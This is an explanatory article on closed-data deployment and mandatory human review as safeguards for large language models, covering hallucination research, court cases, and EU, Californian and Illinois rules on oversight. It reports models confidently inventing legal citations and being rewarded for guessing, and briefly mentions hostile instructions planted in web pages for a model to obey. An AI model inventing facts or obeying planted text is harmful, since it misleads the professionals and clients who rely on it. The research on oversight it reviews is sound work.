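# Closed-data deployment and mandatory professional review as safeguards for large language models

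## What closed data and mandatory professional review mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Hospitals, law firms and public offices use these models to draft letters, summarise records and answer questions about rules. Proposals for making this use safe often rely on two measures. Closed-data deployment limits the data a model learns from, answers from or passes to others. Mandatory professional review requires a qualified person to examine each output, with the power to change or reject it, before it takes effect.

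"Closed data" and "mandatory professional review" can each describe more than one arrangement. A hospital that advertises an assistant on "closed data" may mean that no patient record leaves the building, or that the assistant answers only from the hospital's own manuals. These arrangements guard against different risks. The phrase "a human in the loop" is no clearer. Most of this section distinguishes these meanings, starting with the problem both safeguards share, which is that a model can write a fluent sentence that is false.

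### How a model writes, and why fluent text can be false

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) puts the average token at about three-quarters of an English word. Given a question, the model computes the probability of each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It acquires those probabilities in two stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict a huge body of existing text, which ends at a fixed date called the knowledge cutoff. Further training, often on people's ratings of its answers, then makes it follow instructions. The bare model never looks anything up, so it produces real and invented references by the same mechanism and, as Sharpton and colleagues stress, with the same confidence.

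*UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a British immigration case in the Upper Tribunal, illustrates this ("UK" stands for an anonymous appellant). An adviser had cited a Court of Appeal decision, *Horleston*. The judges could find no such case, and the citation belonged to a dispute about equal pay. The adviser guessed that he had clicked on the AI mode of a Google search by accident. When the judges asked Google's AI about *Horleston*, it named the panel that had supposedly decided the case. When they reworded the question, it named a different panel. All the judges it listed had plausibly been sitting in that court at the time.

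Those answers were correct in form, but their facts were wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain why this is to be expected in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Spelling, grammar and citation format recur throughout the training text, so a model learns them well. Which judges heard a particular case is a one-off detail that a model can't infer from patterns.

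Their proof turns writing into a yes-or-no exam. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. Any language model can double as a judge of validity: count a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Test that judge on a pile made up half of valid texts and half of random errors, and call the share it gets wrong *err*(judge). The share of errors in the model's own writing then obeys

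*err*(writing) ≥ 2 × *err*(judge) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the true frequencies, a gap that pretraining tends to close. For birthdays the fraction |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Where the facts follow no pattern the judge does badly, and so the writer must err. In a simplified setting the bound becomes easy to picture: if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

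The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so choosing better text would not by itself cure the problem. But the proof covers only the model as it comes out of pretraining, and later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". According to Kalai and colleagues, most of the tests developers use to compare models give that answer no more credit than a wrong one, so a model never scores lower by guessing. If a wrong answer lost three points and a right one earned one, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% confident.

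Researchers disagree about how permanent hallucination is. In *LAAF*, a review of accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) call it a property of the way these systems generate text, and say institutions must govern it because waiting will not remove it. Kalai and colleagues blame incentives that developers could change. Neither group thinks today's models are free of hallucination, so an organisation choosing safeguards now must deal with it whichever group is right.

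OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which contains an earlier version of the proof, mentions a common division between output that contradicts the user's prompt and output that contradicts the training data or reality. For professional work, a hallucination needs to be defined as output presented as fact that is false or unsupported by its cited source. Groundedness is the narrower question of whether the cited source supports the statement. A grounded statement can still be wrong, as when an assistant repeats a dose from a superseded manual. An assistant can also give the current dose but cite a page about something else, which makes the statement correct but ungrounded.

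### Four things called closed data

**A selected training corpus** limits what the model learns from. *PRISM-Consult* (2025), a paper on routing patients' cases to specialist models, lists two medical examples: PubMedBERT, which was trained from scratch on biomedical text, and ClinicalBERT, an existing model that was trained further on clinical text. Only training from scratch lets developers select the whole corpus. By the argument above, even a clean corpus leaves the model to guess at facts that the corpus mentions once or not at all.

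**A closed collection** is a fixed set of documents, such as a hospital's guidelines or a firm's precedents, chosen as the material the system is meant to answer from. A common method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the collection for relevant passages and has the model write an answer from them. The collection adds to what the model learned in training but doesn't erase it.

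In a private deployment, the user organisation controls where its staff's inputs go, either by running the system on its own machines or by contract with a provider. Many providers offer public and enterprise versions of the same tool under significantly different data terms, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), so the contract matters more than the brand. For clinical notes, *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction (2026)* says that outside processing also depends on institutional review and regulatory compliance. Running the model locally keeps the text inside the organisation, but it requires hardware that some organisations, such as a dental school, may not be able to afford.

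While it works, a system with **no access to the live web** cannot fetch newly published pages or come across pages written to mislead it.

Hokkaido University Hospital in Sapporo has several of these at once. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that has run there since September 2026. It runs on one server inside the hospital's closed network because the hospital does not let patient data out to cloud services. The developers started from an existing chat application, removed its web search, and gave the model a library of 7,954 files, including the national fee schedule, clinical guidelines and the hospital's own manuals. The model searches and reads these files with document tools, and its answers include the path of the file it used. The deployment is therefore private, with a closed collection and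 no live web, but it uses a general-purpose model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rather than one trained on a selected corpus.

Now rearrange things at the same hospital, in imagination:

- Keep the server, delete the library and connect a web search. The hospital still has a private deployment, provided that no search query carries patient details out.
- Let staff use a consumer chatbot with its search function switched off. The system has no live web, but every note they paste goes to the provider.
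- Load the manuals into that consumer chatbot and tell it to answer questions about hospital rules from them alone, while it browses the web for other jobs. Now the hospital has a closed collection for those questions and no other limit.
- Subscribe to an outside service whose model learned only from biomedical literature, and let it browse and answer freely. Only the training corpus is closed.

Real hospitals differ in this way too. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) reports that University Hospital Bonn runs a model on site and blocks its traffic to outside networks. Radiologists there used the model to correct, translate and simplify reports. These tasks use text supplied by the user and don't require a fixed library, so "closed" in Bonn describes only the network.

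All four limits are also distinct from closed weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's predictions. Some developers publish them for anyone to download, and others keep them and sell access. Whether the weights are published affects who can run the model but doesn't determine what happens to a client's letter, and lawyers' terminology has confused the two questions. The Upper Tribunal warned that uploading confidential documents to an "open source" tool such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain, and it offered Microsoft Copilot as a "closed source" tool without that risk. Spencer West's commentary on the ruling, *Pasting away privilege*, points out that the tools the judges called open-source are, strictly speaking, proprietary hosted services. The Law Gazette more usefully distinguishes the freely accessible version of ChatGPT from private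 instances of Copilot.

The tribunal was concerned about confidentiality and should have said "private deployment". A solicitor who read the ruling literally might avoid open-weight models, even though a firm can download them and run them on its own machines. Hokkaido's hospital runs one such model, Kimi K2.6, on its own premises.

### Review, supervision, appeal and feedback

Professional review takes place after the model produces an output and before that output takes effect. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, describe a system that writes medication instructions for patients to read after a consultation. A reviewer checks whether the text preserves the meaning of its source, whether its safety-relevant claims are consistent with the facts, and whether the particular patient will understand it. The reviewer may then approve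 the text, edit it, send it back or reject it. In their design, only some outputs go to a reviewer, such as those where the dose or timing contradicts the medication record, or where a warning is missing. They regard checking every output by hand as an extreme to avoid, but mandatory review in the strict sense requires it, even for outputs that look fine.

Law already has a narrow form of mandatory professional review. The Upper Tribunal has changed its claim form for judicial review so that a legal representative must sign a statement that every authority cited exists, can be found using the citation given, and supports the point of law in question. A representative who signs when a cited case is false should ordinarily expect to be referred to the regulator. The duty applies whether or not a machine wrote the draft. It covers only the citations, so a hopeless claim can still satisfy it.

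Supervising a running system is different from reviewing each output. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) uses "human-in-the-loop" for a system that needs a person's participation to function, and "human-on-the-loop" for one that runs by itself while a person monitors it and may step in. A supervisor of the medication system would watch how often it raises alerts and how often reviewers override it, and would adjust the settings when those rates drift. This can reveal a fault that no single leaflet shows, but it doesn't protect a patient whose leaflet has already gone out without anyone reviewing it.

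An appeal comes even later, after a decision has taken effect. It happens only if the person affected suspects an error and has the means to pursue it. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore place redress in a separate layer from human oversight.

Human feedback during training happens before either safeguard applies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare sample answers, and the developer turns their preferences into a reward signal used to train the model. These raters influence the model's outputs in general but don't review the specific answer a doctor receives. A vendor can therefore truthfully claim that humans helped train its product even if no human checks what it writes.

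The phrase "human in the loop" is used for several different roles, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces to three sources. In aviation, the human is an operator who prevents harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, a person who authorises an action; and in machine learning, a person whose responses train the system. A rule that requires a human in the loop without naming the task lets an organisation choose the cheapest of these roles.

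### What makes a review substantive

Even a well-timed review can be a mere formality. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that writing on human oversight tends not to specify who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. Jerry and colleagues describe the same gaps in deployed systems, with oversight that amounts to a "nominal approval interface" and gives the reviewer little view of how the system behaves and little power to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues point out that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. By their account, under the European Union's AI Act, the overseer of a high-risk system should be able to interpret its outputs, intervene, and override or disregard them.

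A pharmacist checking the medication instructions needs four things for her review to be substantive rather than nominal. Two of these are evidence and time. She needs to see the prescription and the patient's record beside the draft, because a leaflet can be clear and well written even when the dose is wrong. She also needs time to compare them, which a rule requiring review of every output does not provide. Because nobody can check every output with equal rigour, Sharpton and colleagues would match the effort to how checkable the output is, how expert the checker is and how serious an error would be.

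The reviewer's competence also has to fit the task. A pharmacist who can spot a dangerous combination of drugs may be a poor judge of whether a patient with a cognitive disability will understand the wording of a leaflet. She also needs the authority to reject a leaflet, in practice as well as formally. If holding one back leads to a complaint from the ward and criticism for slowness, she has less authority than her job description suggests.

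Review is nominal when the reviewer signs off without enough of the four conditions to find and correct errors. From outside, the two kinds of review look the same because both end in a signature. Even when all four conditions are met, a reviewer may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence or to miss what it leaves out.

### Which failure each measure is meant to stop

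Besides false statements and the disclosure of confidential information, two other failures matter: hostile text and unsuitable decisions. Hostile text is an instruction that someone plants in a web page or document, hoping the model will follow it. An unsuitable decision is wrong for the person concerned, though it may rest on true, well-sourced statements. For example, an assistant might correctly quote the standard dose of a drug for a patient whose kidneys cannot clear it. The table shows which failures each measure is meant to address, not how well it works. A dash means that the measure does not address that failure.

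| Measure | False statements | Disclosure of confidential information | Hostile text in sources | Unsuitable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected training corpus | Keeps known errors out of what the model learns | – | – | – |
| Closed collection | Supplies vetted text to answer from | – | Admits only documents the organisation chose | – |
| Private deployment | – | Keeps inputs under the organisation's control | – | – |
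| No live web | Shuts out unvetted pages | Closes one route out | Shuts out planted web pages | – |
| Professional review | Reviewer corrects or rejects them | – | – | Reviewer changes or rejects them |

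## The case for closed data and professional review

Supporters of closed data want people to supply the facts and the model to supply the wording. In *To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute argue that someone who needs a true answer should give the model vetted facts and ask it only to change their form. They write about science and education, but most of their argument applies to other fields too. Supporters of professional review add that a person who knows the case, and who will answer for the result, should read the text before anyone acts on it.

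"Zero-shot translation" usually refers to translation between human languages. Mittelstadt and colleagues extend it to any change of form, such as turning notes into prose, technical text into plain English, or data into the code that draws a graph. "Zero-shot" means that the user chooses the material and the target form, and nobody trained the model for that particular job.

### Supplying the facts

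The argument starts from the claim that developers train large language models to be helpful and convincing rather than to tell the truth, and that accuracy is only part of what makes an answer useful. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that the training text contains false claims, jokes and fiction, and that a model tends to favour whatever appears in it most often. A model can therefore repeat a popular misconception instead of a correct statement that rarely appears in the text.

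Human ratings during later training don't fix this. Raters reward answers that sound useful and human, and they can spot falsehoods only in subjects they know. Even having lawyers rate the legal answers would not guarantee accuracy, because the right answer often depends on context and the model picks its words partly at random. Such training may even do harm, since the model acquires an expert's confident tone without the expert's knowledge or responsibility. Mittelstadt and colleagues worry more about small errors and oversimplifications, which can fool even experts, than about obvious fabrications. Users who find a model reliable on easily checked facts come to trust it on claims they can't verify.

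They wrote about ChatGPT and Bard in 2023, and models have become far more capable since. But their premise is about what developers reward, and according to Kalai and colleagues, developers still reward guessing.

If nobcan rely on the model as a source, the user has to provide one. In a press release, *Large Language Models pose risk to science with false answers* (2023), Mittelstadt and colleagues distinguish between a model repeating a falsehood from its training text and making up a new one. A vetted source should reduce both errors, because the model no longer has to supply the facts. It also makes the output easier to check, since anyone with the source can look for statements that have no basis in it.

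Their example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. On 1 October 2023 they gave ChatGPT 3.5 two prompts. The first asked only for a summary of the law, and the answer included the plausible but wrong claim that an organisation needs people's explicit consent to process their personal data. Consent is only one of several legal grounds. An employer, for example, can use a worker's bank details to pay her wages because the employment contract requires it. The second prompt supplied a list of facts, including the legal grounds, from guidance by the UK's data protection regulator, and asked for a two-paragraph summary of the list. That summary correctly presented consent as one of several grounds.

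To catch the mistake, a reader of the first summary has to know the law already or look it up, and nothing in the text shows which sentence to doubt. A reader of the second can check it against the list of grounds without being a data protection lawyer, as long as someone competent vetted the list.

The example is weak evidence. It shows how the method works but not how often, because it consists of only one pair of prompts. The model is also now old, and the vetted list contained the very point that the unrestricted answer got wrong.

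Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that zero-shot translation is no "silver bullet". The model still makes errors, even when the task looks well defined, because translation draws on its knowledge of the world. If a user asks for a program that uses an obscure software library, the model may call nonexistent functions with plausible names. The user then has to supply the library's documentation as well. Elsewhere in the same article they write that the method "can ensure LLMs tell the truth", which their caveat contradicts. The defensible claim is that a supplied source should make errors rarer and easier to find.

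The method also limits the model's use as a source of new knowledge, a drawback they accept. They think plenty of useful work remains, much of it transferring data between machines and formats, a dull task that laboratory staff still do by hand.

Zero-shot translation uses the smallest possible closed collection, a text the user has chosen for one task. The radiologists in Bonn who have a model correct or simplify a report already work this way. The assistant in Hokkaido is further from the proposal, because the hospital chose the library but the model selects which files to read. Its users therefore can't be sure it started from the right document.

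### What a professional adds

A language model can reword an accurate source accurately and still give bad advice. Suppose a solicitor asks a model for a letter demanding payment of an overdue invoice, supplies the contract and the invoice, and gets back a letter that states both correctly. She also knows something that neither document mentions, which is that her client hopes to win a larger order from the same customer next month and would rather wait for the money than lose the customer.

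Much of what a professional knows about a case comes from direct contact, such as a doctor examining a patient or a social worker visiting a home. Some of what they notice never reaches a file, so a larger or better collection of records would not supply it.

A professional also owes duties to the client. A lawyer, unlike a model, must do competent work and must not mislead the court, whatever tools she used to prepare the case. *Professional associations are reasserting AI guidance* (Allen, 2024) compares a language model to a new intern without an intern's redeeming features. A human intern doesn't want to mislead her colleagues, cares what they think of her and improves with their feedback, whereas a model responds only to its training and the prompt.

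The risk of losing a licence gives professionals a reason to fulfil these duties. According to Allen, the regulators of lawyers, engineers, doctors and accountants tell their members not to use a model's output verbatim unless they have checked every word. Skimming isn't enough, and a professional who ignores the rule is reckless and likely to face sanctions. The Upper Tribunal's threat to refer representatives who sign for false citations creates the same incentive. A reviewer who spent years qualifying stands to lose more by approving an error than she gains by saving twenty minutes, but only if the error is discovered.

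A signature also shows the client whom to ask. If a patient wants to know why her leaflet lists two tablets when she used to take one, the pharmacist who approved it can open the record and either explain the change or admit the mistake. A regulator can question the same pharmacist later.

All of this concerns who has the knowledge and the motive to look for errors. It doesn't establish that professionals find them.

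### Why the two measures go together

A known source gives the reviewer something to check against. The judges in the *Horleston* case had no such source. Without one, a checker has to keep searching until she is confident that a cited decision doesn't exist. If the adviser had used a system that answers from a fixed library of judgments and links each citation to a file, anyone could have opened the file and seen whether it supported the point.

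A reviewer who has the source beside the draft can look for a passage that supports each statement, and so find anything the model added. She can also read through the source to find what the model left out. This second check takes longer, because the source is usually longer than the draft, and it is possible only if someone has defined the source, since nobody could check a draft against the whole web.

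The benefits of closed data and professional review should multiply, because a vetted source can help both the model and the reviewer. In a hypothetical example, 10 of every 100 drafts contain an error when the model answers from memory, and a reviewer with nothing to compare them to catches half, so five faulty drafts get through. If a vetted source reduces the number of faulty drafts to four, and the reviewer uses the same source to catch three of them, one gets through. If the source helped only the model, two would get through. This example assumes that a closed collection lowers the error rate and that having the source raises the catch rate. Both are empirical claims that need evidence.

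A professional is also needed at the start, to choose the documents and remove any manual that is out of date. One careful decision at this stage protects every later draft. The final reading is still necessary when the collection is well kept. Allen warns that even systems a company builds for internal use and trains on its own data can produce plausible falsehoods.

Private deployment has a secondary role, which is to let professionals safely give the model confidential information. This information often includes the most important facts about a case. A doctor, for example, can ask the model to work from a patient's record only if the record can be shared with it safely.

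### Rules that require review

Legislators and professional bodies have adopted review much more readily than closed data. Their rules differ on who must review, what they must review, and how early.

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) treats checking as part of a lawyer's existing duty of competence whenever she relies on a generative AI tool. How much she must check depends on the tool and the task. If she has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate, she needn't read every remaining contract herself. Before filing court papers, however, she must review the analysis and citations and correct any errors, including the omission of a controlling authority. This standard is looser than the every-word rule that Allen describes. The opinion interprets the association's model rules and isn't binding by itself, because each state adopts and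 enforces its own rules.

California went further for health insurance. Its Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers insurers and health plans that use AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. A licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, must make the decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Because this duty applies to each case before a denial takes effect, it is mandatory professional review in the strict sense. The software must also use the patient's own clinical information where applicable and may not rely solely on group data, which is the closest any rule described here comes to requiring closed data.

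In Illinois, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act has governed AI in therapy since August 2025. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and for support such as preparing session notes, but they remain responsible for everything it produces. They must review and approve any treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation that the AI generates. Even with review, they may not let the AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The ban on conversations makes sense because a chatbot's reply reaches the client immediately, leaving no time for review.

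#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, and it splits the duty between provider and deployer. In the European Commission's online text, *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. *Article 26* of the same text requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

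Competence and authority are two of the four conditions for substantive review. Time is a third, but Article 26 covers it only if "support" is read to include it. Neither article requires a licence or names a profession. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the reviewer should be, and in practice the deployer decides.

These articles also do not generally require anyone to review each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing people's faces at a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. For language models in high-risk uses, Article 14 requires that a person be able to step in, which is closer to supervision than to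 review.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before many of them were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. The legislators said that delays to technical standards and national enforcement arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

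If a private employer's recruitment tool was on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The Omnibus also softened a separate duty on staff training, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient. The people who oversee high-risk systems still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.

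The high-risk category is also narrower than its name suggests. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a list of examples for courts, classifies a tool as high-risk if it drafts the reasoning of a judgment, or if it analyses the facts of a case, picks out precedents for the judge and suggests how they apply. Tools that search a database by keyword or transcribe hearings are not high-risk. Nor is a public case-law database that answers searches in ordinary language and summarises published decisions, because the Commission regards that as a narrow procedural task. The category covers tools for judicial authorities and for alternative dispute resolution, so it doesn't reach a solicitor who uses a chatbot to research her own client's case, and her duty to check the output comes from her profession's rules instead.

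Human review doesn't by itself take a tool out of the high-risk category. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that recommends whether a court should admit a claim remains high-risk even if court staff look at the recommendation afterwards, because the recommendation is so close to the final decision.

#### The GDPR

The oldest of these rules, Article 22 of the GDPR, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank could let a model refuse loans without human involvement only if the decision was necessary for a contract with the applicant, authorised by law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent.

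If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the customer obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The human intervention resembles an appeal more than a review, because the decision already exists and the customer has to ask. Article 22 does not set any qualification for the person who intervenes.

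The restriction on automated decisions affects review before a decision mainly indirectly. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated when it happens without human intervention, so an organisation that wants to avoid the restriction has a reason to involve a person in the decision from the start.

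The text of Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate package of amendments to the EU's data laws, including the GDPR. The campaign group EDRi believed the proposed change to Article 22 would weaken it, and reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states had dropped that change. The package was still before the Council and the European Parliament in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

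## The case against relying on them

California, Illinois and the European Union rely on a person to catch software errors. Critics disagree about what should replace this approach. Some want public bodies to prove that oversight works before adopting a system. Others would place the main duty on the companies that build the models. A third group would let a well-tested system act alone, because a reviewer takes time and can change a right decision to a wrong one.

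Most of this criticism concerns review, but it also affects closed data. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that a model with a vetted source still makes errors, and someone has to find them. If reviewers can't find them, a model restricted to closed data has to be accurate enough to use without review.

### Oversight that people cannot provide

According to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), governments rarely check whether the people they appoint as overseers can do the job. Green collected 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills, that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

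He argues that governments justify a flawed algorithm by pointing to a person who will correct it, but that people can't reliably do so. An oversight rule therefore removes an objection to the algorithm while the danger remains.

Most of Green's evidence concerns the second premise. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves whatever the machine recommends, although European and British data protection authorities insist that such approval doesn't count as human involvement. Officials with discretion have real power, but the studies Green cites find that people often defer to wrong recommendations and override sound ones. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates.

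The documents that call for meaningful oversight don't define it precisely. Together, they say that an overseer should understand the system, weigh all the relevant information and have the authority to disagree. Green doubts that these conditions achieve much. Judges, for example, already have that authority. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

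He also sees a deeper problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted among the "ironies of automation". An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's bad predictions, which is harder than their previous job.

The legitimising effect is clearest in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a risk score that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in such scores, but it let judges consult them as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and the court's worries return if it is. This is a good objection to the court's reasoning,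 but it doesn't defeat every rule of review. A rule could openly let a tool change decisions and rely on judges to filter out its mistakes, which returns to the empirical question of whether they can.

Oversight can also shift blame from the people who deploy a system to the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, because the chief and the vendors chose to put such a system into use.

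Green proposes "institutional oversight" as an alternative to letting algorithms make government decisions alone or banning them altogether. It has two stages. First, a government agency must justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed and that it improves their decisions. The public then reviews that justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm until it wins approval.

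In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) reach a similar diagnosis, from starting points that they admit are far apart. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they notice a weakness in an algorithm and add a human to make up for it, assuming that the strengths of the two simply add up. But a combined system has failures of its own. For instance, if software takes over the routine cases, the official gets less practice and may be worse at the hard ones.

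Crootof and colleagues would therefore regulate the whole system of person, machine and workplace. They take lessons from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, and treat the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an "anti-example". They also ask lawmakers to specify the human's role, which could include correcting errors, taking over when the machine fails, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected, answering for the result, or slowing the process down.

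Supporters of review can use that list. Green's evidence is about correcting errors, and a benefits officer who corrects few of them may still be someone a claimant can talk to and hold responsible. But a rule with that purpose should state it, because having an officer to talk to does not protect a claimant from a wrong calculation.

The best reply to Green is that he studied a different kind of output, mostly predictions. A judge who sees a risk score can't look up whether the defendant will be arrested next year, whereas a pharmacist with a draft leaflet can look up the dose. Green himself says it is an open empirical question whether oversight can be improved. He cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he thinks it is promising to have people commit to a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

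So his evidence doesn't show that review must fail when the text can be checked, but it does undermine the case for requiring review without evidence that it works. His demand that an organisation produce evidence for its own form of oversight is reasonable for language models too.

### When checking uses up the hours saved

Looking things up takes time, and organisations usually adopt language models to save time. Relins and Birks (2026) base their case against review on this conflict in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about British policing that has not yet been peer reviewed.

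Critics of these safeguards accept that review can work for a narrow tool, one that developers built and tested for a single task. For example, a face-matching system gives a police officer a score with a known error rate. The officer doesn't check how the system reached the score. She decides whether the match makes sense, using facts the system can't know, such as that the suspect was in custody that night.

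A general-purpose model that summarises a case file does the analysis itself. If its summary leaves out an earlier report of violence, the officer can notice the omission only if she already knows the file or reads it. In the first case she didn't need the summary, and in the second she is doing the work the model was supposed to save her. Relins and Birks conclude that it is incoherent to promise both the full saving in labour and the full benefit of human judgement. The explanation a model attaches to its summary doesn't help much either, since the model may have reached its conclusion in some other way.

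Suppose, for illustration, that an officer needs an hour to read a file and write the summary herself, while a model drafts one in a minute. If she spends 15 minutes tracing each statement in the draft back to the file, she still saves 44 minutes. If she also spends 40 minutes reading the whole file for omissions, she saves only four.

"Incoherent" is therefore too strong a general verdict. Checking a citation or a sum is usually much quicker than producing the document around it, and a police force might accept a small saving in exchange for better summaries. Relins and Birks didn't measure working times, so we can't tell from their paper how often checking is quick. The conflict becomes serious when managers have already budgeted for the hours they expect to save. Relins and Birks cite a UK government review that puts the unrealised savings from fully digitising public services at more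 than £45 billion a year, with AI-driven automation as a central part of the plan. A manager who has promised a share of those savings will find it hard to give reviewers the time they need.

Supporters could answer, as Sharpton and colleagues do, that people should check output more carefully when an error would be more serious. Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can tell in advance which tasks those are. A summary of an incident can look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is at risk. The objection is fair, but it is a reason to recheck a document when its use changes rather than to stop prioritizing checks by risk.

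They recommend that police forces use narrow tools where these can do the job, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until an independent body decides there is enough research evidence on specific policing tasks. They classify a system by its underlying model, so an assistant restricted to a closed collection, such as a force's own manuals, would still count as general-purpose and be subject to the pause.

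### A duty on the companies that build the models

A reviewer sees one output at a time, but in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) are concerned with harm that accumulates over a great many outputs. They also proposed zero-shot translation and still recommend it, though they don't think careful users and voluntary technical fixes are enough.

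They call the problem "careless speech". The term covers text that answers a factual question, that an average user would reasonably take as true, and that has at least one of seven defects. The text may:

- state something false or invented
- rely mainly on one viewpoint where several are established
- leave out context that the reader needs
- give no sign of uncertainty
- give no source
- cite a source that it isn't based on
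- summarise a real source inaccurately.

The last two matter for closed collections, because a model can misread even a carefully chosen document. In December 2023 the researchers asked Microsoft's Bing why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted, though he never had been. Bing's answer described a made-up scandal and linked to a real *Financial Times* article that discussed the troubles of both Johnson and Donald Trump.

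An inaccurate answer immediately misinforms anyone who believes it. Inaccurate answers also harm everyone more slowly, as people publish them, developers train new models on them, and the errors and omissions spread. Majority accounts of history or science may crowd out minority ones. This can happen even if no single answer is bad enough for anyone to sue over or notice.

This slow harm is a forecast. Wachter and colleagues say a full account of it would be impossible at this stage, and they offer a mechanism and examples but no measurement. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the harm is unknown.

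#### What the duty would require

EU law imposes few duties to tell the truth, and most of them apply to public bodies or to particular professions and sectors. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot. The law regulates doctors and, to some extent, websites that publish medical information. The chatbot draws on stored text like a website but gives personal, persuasive advice like a doctor, and no legal framework was written for that combination.

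They propose a legal duty on providers to minimise careless speech. It would cover narrow-purpose models, general-purpose models and commercial products derived from either. The core demands are the same for all of them:

- Providers must take steps to align their models with "ground truth", and must draw on varied and representative sources instead of letting the most frequent statement win.
- They must report to public institutions and civil society on how they do this.
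- On contentious topics they must consult the people concerned, and the public must have a part in decisions about fine-tuning and guardrails, so that no company becomes the sole judge of what is true.

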